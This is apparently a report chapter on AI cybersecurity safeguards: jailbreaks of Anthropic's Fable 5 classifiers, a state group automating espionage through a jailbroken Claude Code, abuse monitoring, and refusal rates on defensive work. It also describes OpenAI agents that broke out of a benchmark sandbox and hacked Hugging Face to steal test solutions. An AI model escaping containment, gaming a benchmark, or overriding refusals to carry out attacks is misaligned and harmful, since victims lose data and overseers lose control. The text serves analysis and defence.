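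That demonstration was easier to beat than a real service would have been. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as it found them.

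For the successor, Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and no universal jailbreak. The evidence that it is harder to break than the old design is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the successor, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old design. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the prize programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

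Anthropic also says the new system cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop probably came from changes other than the new design, because the paper's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the final system added about 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt old one did.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers have a shorter record. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. UK AISI made progress towards one despite having only a brief period to test them.

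### Why a good classifier still blocks so many people

If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful (all figures in this example are invented). A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block about 50,000 harmless requests. A stricter one that catches 99 but flags 2% of the rest will block about 200,000. The stricter classifier stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones, or about 37,500 for each additional harmful request stopped.

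That tradeoff looks better once repeated attempts are taken into account. If an attacker makes ten attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. With the stricter classifier, it is about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the provider can also learn from those failures and ban the account.

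The right setting depends on how much damage a successful request could do and how disruptive a false alarm is. The hand-over to Opus 4.8 makes false alarms less disruptive, which is one reason Anthropic could accept such a wide margin on Fable 5. An open-weight developer has less reason to accept the same trade-off on its hosted service, because false alarms would annoy honest customers while a determined attacker could download the model and avoid the classifier completely.

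### The June order

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its own researchers had got past Fable 5's guardrails. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday the administration gave Anthropic its 90-minute ultimatum, and at 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

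The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which lets the government privately notify one company that it needs an export licence, according to the Harvard Law Review. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

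### What each side said

Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted to a minor finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed a few simple flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no provider could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones.

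After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

The administration described a much more serious failure. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and one accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).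 In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

They also disagreed about who had refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call had contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

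Anthropic's relationship with the government was already strained. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without being threatened.

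Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It named the models that could reproduce the results, so its claim is easy to check, while the officials who described a complete failure gave no test results. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also said that CAISI, part of the same department that issued the order, had tested both the old and the new guardrails and considered them extraordinarily strong.

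The government's concern was still reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the guardrails were the only thing keeping Mythos's hacking skills from the public. Officials who had just learned of a way around them could not know how serious it was. That supports a short pause for Fable 5 while the flaw was investigated. It is a much weaker reason for cutting off Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders could use and which had no cyber guardrails to bypass.

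### How the models came back

On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

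Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique and is little guide to how the model would handle a new one. To reassure the government, Anthropic had again widened the safety margin to stop something it considered harmless. As a result, the classifier also flagged more of its customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

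As a closed provider, Anthropic could at least make this repair. It withdrew the model within hours, trained a new classifier and applied it to every user in less than three weeks. Its control over access also hurt users, who lost the model overnight because of a dispute that didn't involve most of them. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

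### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

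The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for results that match an expert's work or greatly speed it up.
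- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero.

The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is.

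Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

Amazon's technique would presumably also be CJS-0 under Anthropic's account of the June incident, since other models could do the same things. Under the administration's account, it would score highly for both capability gain and breadth. The scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have focused the argument on whether other models could produce the same results, which both sides could have tested in an afternoon.

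Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, so its baseline rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. A technique rated CJS-3 in June could be rated CJS-0 by December even if nobody has fixed it.

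## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code: how abuse monitoring works

Abuse monitoring can catch misuse that guardrails such as Fable 5's classifiers let through. The best-known example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed on November 13, 2025.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

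The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs with little supervision. The group built software that split each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude and collected the results. It also got past the training that should have made Claude refuse. After that, a person only had to enter a target, and Claude would start exploring the target's network.

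Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that one operator using Claude had done the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

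These estimates leave out the work of building the framework, which people did. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part of the operation. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

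### From logs to bans

Monitoring begins with logs, which record what each account asked, how the model answered and when. Automated systems search these logs for warning signs. Anthropic uses YARA rules, patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious code, and classifiers trained on cyberattacks. Graham testified that one of these systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity.

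Anthropic said the sustained nature of the attack gave it away. At its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected its shorter announcement the next day.)

Investigators then had to link activity that the group had divided among many accounts and routed through a network that hid where it came from. No one can read every conversation on a service as large as Claude, so Anthropic also uses software that summarises large numbers of them. Anthropic described this technique in March 2025 as a way to find patterns of misuse.

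Once investigators have a set of linked accounts, they try to work out what the users are doing and, if possible, who they are. In this case, the hidden network, the choice of targets and the operators' work schedule all pointed to China. The operators worked from nine to six with a lunch break, took weekends off, and stopped for a Chinese holiday in the middle of the operation.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also gave technical details to partners, including rival AI laboratories with which it had agreements to share threat information. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. This is the usual cycle described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, in which each investigation helps to improve the guardrails.

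### How harmless requests add up

Each job the framework gave Claude looked legitimate by itself, since security staff scan networks and test passwords every day. Monitoring can combine many weak signals into strong evidence of abuse.

To use invented numbers, suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask for certain technical tasks. If the signals are independent, each different task of this kind triples the odds:

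odds that the account belongs to an attacker = (1 / 100,000) × 3ⁿ, where n is the number of different suspicious tasks

After one task, the probability that an account belongs to an attacker is 3 in 100,000, far too low to justify a ban. After ten tasks, it is about 37%. If the attacker spreads the ten tasks over ten accounts, the probability for each account stays at 3 in 100,000, so detection depends heavily on whether the provider can link the accounts. Even at 37%, most of the suspected accounts are innocent, so a person should review each one before the provider bans it.

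Real signals are not independent, because an authorised tester might ask for all ten tasks. Counting signals also would not have singled out GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a standard catalogue of hacking techniques to compare it with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out for how its framework chained the techniques together and let Claude carry them out. Anthropic is developing ways to detect that kind of behaviour directly.

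### What critics wanted to see

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too.

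Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but she wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools and how often people had needed to intervene.

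Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This sharing did little to help victims that had no such agreement and that Anthropic had not identified.

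The critics were right that outsiders could not check the most striking claims. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed and volume of requests in logs that only it held, and Klein said he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China. The general claim that attackers use AI agents this way has more support. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, with little apparent human oversight. Anthropic's next big threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was also more forthcoming and included indicators for several of the operations it described.

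### What providers usually find

Most misuse is less dramatic than GTG-1002's campaign. Google found that attackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Some use them on a large scale. The North Korean group APT45, for example, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that exploits worked.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases from a three-month period, including scams, fake job schemes, covert influence operations and cyberattacks. Four of the ten probably originated in China. In an October update, OpenAI said the people it caught were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of two scams and four covert influence operations.

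Guru and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network (lateral movement). The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The researchers chose accounts they knew a lot about, so their percentages may not hold for misuse in general.

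A provider often sees a different part of an operation than everyone else does. One Russian espionage group used Claude to help run attacks on Ukrainian and other European targets. The group also broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to send malware to guests. Microsoft published its own report on the hotel technique in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic could see how the group used AI to build and run its tools, which someone with only the malware would have had to guess.

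Influence operations can be easier to stop early, because operators use a chatbot to plan and write material before publishing it. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest, and Anthropic removed the account before the network built a real audience.

Anthropic has banned far more accounts than these case studies suggest. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The figure was 1.45 million for the second half, according to Anthropic (2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals include spies, spammers and people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The nearly eightfold rise between the last two periods could reflect more abuse, better detection or a surge in automatically created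 accounts, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

### Harm before detection

Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 within two weeks and then took ten days to map the operation, so the last ban could have come more than three weeks after the first attack. The bans cut the campaign short, but by then the group had stolen data from several victims.

Other attackers have moved much faster. In 2026 Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. In one attack, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days can protect later victims, but the first ones need a guardrail that works immediately or good defences of their own.

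### Stolen and resold access

Bans are less effective against attackers who use someone else's account, as many do. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer, and they sometimes leave these keys exposed in apps or public code. A thief who finds one can use the model for free, and the provider attributes the activity to the key's owner.

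In spring 2026 one French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the campaign got into the internal systems of at least 14. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

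Resellers also sell access to AI models. Google found attackers using software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. This lets resellers share accounts among customers and can hide any one customer's pattern of use from the provider. Other tools register accounts automatically and cancel them almost at once, so attackers lose little when an account is banned. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces these pooling services leave.

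Some resellers cheat their own customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

A provider can respond by checking customers' identities, but this doesn't stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a verified customer. Customers have to guard their keys as carefully as their passwords. Banning a compromised account may also cut off an innocent business.

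### Attackers who switch models

An attacker who loses access to one model can try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI had earlier caught a probable Russian influence operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. Each provider sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models, which is the main argument for sharing findings.

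When Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, the group lost access to Claude but kept its framework, which had been the hardest part to build. It could presumably connect the framework to another model. By September 2026, Anthropic was warning that anyone could download public tools that reproduced much of the framework.

A company that hosts an open-weight model could join the same sharing agreements. If the attackers ran the model themselves, each victim could still detect its own break-in, but nobody would have logs pointing to the other victims.

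Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a state-backed group to build something in-house instead of using Claude, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was better at programming and at working independently. If he is right, closed providers can monitor some of the most dangerous users partly because they have the best models. That advantage will shrink if open-weight models become good enough for the same work.

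### Misuse that nobody counts

The figures above count only the misuse that providers caught, and none shows what share of all misuse that is. A provider that bans 1,000 attackers has missed another 1,000 if its monitoring finds half of all attackers, and 9,000 if it finds a tenth.

There is some evidence that monitoring misses abuse. Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner. In another case, the hacker whose files OALABS obtained used two closed models that flagged very few violations.

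Cases like these could provide a rough estimate of how much misuse a provider's monitoring catches. If outsiders discovered 20 operations without the provider's help, and the provider had already flagged 12 of them, its monitoring would be catching about 60% of the kind of operation that outsiders can find. The rate for all misuse would probably be lower, since the most careful attackers evade both the provider and outsiders. Providers could publish this comparison without revealing how their detection works.

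### The cost to privacy

Anthropic could tell from its logs when GTG-1002 took lunch breaks, and the logs contain similar details about everyone else. In another case, Anthropic worked out that two suspected Chinese hackers were undergraduates in Hunan, and that one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A provider could learn just as much about someone it wrongly suspected, though few people will object to it investigating suspected spies so thoroughly.

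How long a provider keeps its logs determines which patterns it can find. A provider that deletes them after a day can't connect requests made a week apart. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which would cover a campaign like GTG-1002's up to the point of detection, but not one spread over a year. Keeping logs longer gives investigators more data to search, but also leaves more for a thief to steal or a government to demand. Anthropic says the official requests it handles can cover the content of conversations as well as account records.

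Anthropic was introducing identity checks for a few uses by April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). Such checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but they also add to the information a provider holds by tying a person's conversations to a legal identity.

Monitoring also leads to mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans, about one in nine. Those 42,000 are less than 0.4% of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the period, but the figure excludes people who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

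## The Hugging Face breach: when guardrails blocked the defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. When Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help investigate, the models' guardrails blocked the requests.

OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one, in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The only outside service they could use was one that installed software packages. On July 8 they started exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service, and they reached the internet.

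The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store ExploitGym's solutions, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its production systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. In a technical report the next month, OpenAI added that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so the agents seem to have looked for ways to cheat mostly when they were stuck.

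According to the timeline quoted in Schneier’s *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The agents had also stolen credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. On June 27, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity during an earlier ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. A closed provider can monitor everything its models do, but this helps only if someone acts on the warnings.

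The breach is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's guardrails work, because OpenAI had turned off its classifiers and reduced the models' refusals for the test. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. But OpenAI could not simply have left its classifiers on, because they would have flagged the hacking that the benchmark required, even though OpenAI had authorised it.

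### Locked out of the investigation

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Staff first sent the material to closed models through the providers' paid services. The guardrails blocked these requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the models. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later report identified them as Claude Opus and Fable.

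The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own hardware. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, which they said would usually take days. GLM-5.2 also deciphered most of the code the agents had encrypted. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that this choice of model attracted more attention than the attack.

Hugging Face itself estimated that GLM-5.2 saved days compared with the usual way of doing the work. That estimate does not show that GLM-5.2 did the job better than Claude would have without the block. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* also points out that having to switch models delayed the response.

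Running the model locally also meant that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems. If the staff had used an OpenAI model, they would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked them.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident. It also said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

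### The same words from attackers and defenders

To investigate a break-in with an AI model, a defender has to paste in the intruder's commands, which the model's classifier is trained to catch. The classifier has only the text, which usually doesn't show whether the user works for the victim or the intruder, and it can't verify a user's claim about this. Anthropic acknowledges the problem for penetration testing and similar work, where it says the difference between legitimate and harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

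Hugging Face's requests should have been easier. Anthropic counts log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign, so any blocks on that work are probably false positives caused by Anthropic's safety margin. Handing requests from Fable 5 to an Opus model apparently didn't help, since Hugging Face had trouble with Opus as well.

The best measurements of how often this happens come from older models. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate for all three models together varied greatly by task:

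| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The last row seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience, since its staff were also analysing logs. The difference is probably that Hugging Face's log recorded an attack, while the students' log requests contained little that resembled one.

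The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But they were responding to more than keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from suspicious terms and claims of authorisation, and another from a numerical representation of each request's meaning. Given one refused and one answered request, the first program would pick out the refused one about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the second about 83% of the time. The models seem to have learned what harmful requests generally look like, and much defensive work looks similar.

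The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This pattern is partly reasonable, because attackers often claim to be security researchers. An unsupported claim is therefore weak evidence of good intentions and may even be a sign of a jailbreak.

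These percentages are a poor guide to what a defender would experience in late 2026, when refusal rates could be higher or lower. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals. The study also examined only the models' own responses, not separate classifiers like Fable 5's.

One remedy is to judge requests by what the answer would make possible. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each request on five dimensions: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The method ignores the user's stated intent. It would probably have favoured answering Hugging Face's requests,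 because explaining an attack that has already happened helps the victim a great deal and gives an attacker little. It is less useful for a request to write a new exploit, which may be equally valuable to a penetration tester and an attacker.

### Checking the person instead of the request

Trusted access deals with those harder cases by checking the user in advance. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to write the same exploit, and 990 are professionals and 10 are criminals (invented figures). Because the requests are identical, a classifier that checks only the request has to allow all of them or block all of them. If the provider has vetted 600 of the professionals and mistakenly approved one criminal, it can help those 601 people and refuse the rest. This blocks nine of the ten criminals, but 390 professionals are also refused.

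OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals verify their identity on a ChatGPT web page, and companies apply on behalf of a team. OpenAI later added further tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model more permissive about security work.

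Anthropic ran its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals separately from Project Glasswing until October 2026, when it began moving Glasswing members into the programme's Specialized Access tier. All three of the programme's tiers include Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks. The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted life scientists as well as cyber defenders, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

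Vetting doesn't remove every restriction. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology services company WWT, says both programmes make it easier to get help analysing malware, judging whether attackers could exploit a flaw, and checking patches. Ransomware and mass data theft remain off limits to everyone. WWT adds that some applicants report approval within one business day.

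### Who is left out

Few organisations had access to Mythos when Hugging Face needed help. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 after the June expansion of Glasswing. The new members worked in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it chose well. The October tiers opened the programme to more applicants.

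Even prominent companies can lack access. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own programme only after the breach. Joining earlier would have given the staff another model to try, though it would not have unblocked Claude.

Applying for approval during an attack may be too late, even if it takes only a day. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a security industry post-mortem of the breach, wrote in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that a tested model is a fallback and an exception process is not.

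Approved defenders can also lose access, as vetted users of Mythos 5 did for at least two weeks under the June export controls.

Privacy is another obstacle. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them, such as when a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no data or uses the model through another company's platform. This is reasonable, because a provider that relaxes its guardrails has to rely more on monitoring. But an organisation barred by contract or law from sharing evidence may be unable to accept that monitoring, and would have to choose between a stronger model and keeping its data private.

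An open-weight model avoids the application and the monitoring, but it requires hardware and expertise. Cisco Talos notes that most security teams lack these, while Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business. These teams could rent capacity from a host that adds no guardrails of its own, or keep a smaller local model for requests that their main one refuses. Cisco Talos also suggests that the organisations in an industry could jointly fund and govern a shared model, though they would have to agree on the rules and might all need it at once.

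Z.ai has made these gaps part of its case for open weights. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It also promised an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work.

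The argument is strong for incident response. A hospital's two-person security team needs to understand an attack as urgently as a bank does, but is less likely to have applied to a vetting programme before the attack. The argument is weaker for finding flaws, since many volunteer maintainers of open-source software already had more reports from Glasswing than they could handle. Closed providers can also help these maintainers without giving them a restricted model. OpenAI says its free security scanning has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to SecurityBrief UK.

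Attackers can download the same tools. Uren agreed that open-weight models were filling a gap American laboratories had left, but he expected the models to be able to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face before long. Z.ai evidently saw some of this danger, because it planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Small teams would then have to apply to Z.ai for those functions, much as they do to Anthropic and OpenAI.

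Most of what Hugging Face needed was less dangerous than that. GLM-5.2 could explain an attack carried out by models that were much better at hacking. Closed providers could therefore let anyone analyse an attack that has already happened, and require identity checks only from people who want help carrying out a new one.

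## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model for its worst use before publishing it

Hugging Face could rely on GLM-5.2 during the breach partly because nobody could withdraw the model or add guardrails to it. That permanence is a problem if a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. OpenAI had to plan for this when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, after keeping its language models closed for a long time.

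Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore altered gpt-oss-120b themselves, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the result. They called this method malicious fine-tuning and kept the altered copies private.

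OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set out two questions for the tests: whether an adversary could raise the model to the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both and published the weights. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right rule, as long as a different answer would have stopped the release.

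### The imagined attacker and the yardstick

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a similar model from scratch. The researchers simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's third category, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that category and further training seemed unlikely to change that.

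One altered copy refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained other copies to be better at biology or hacking.

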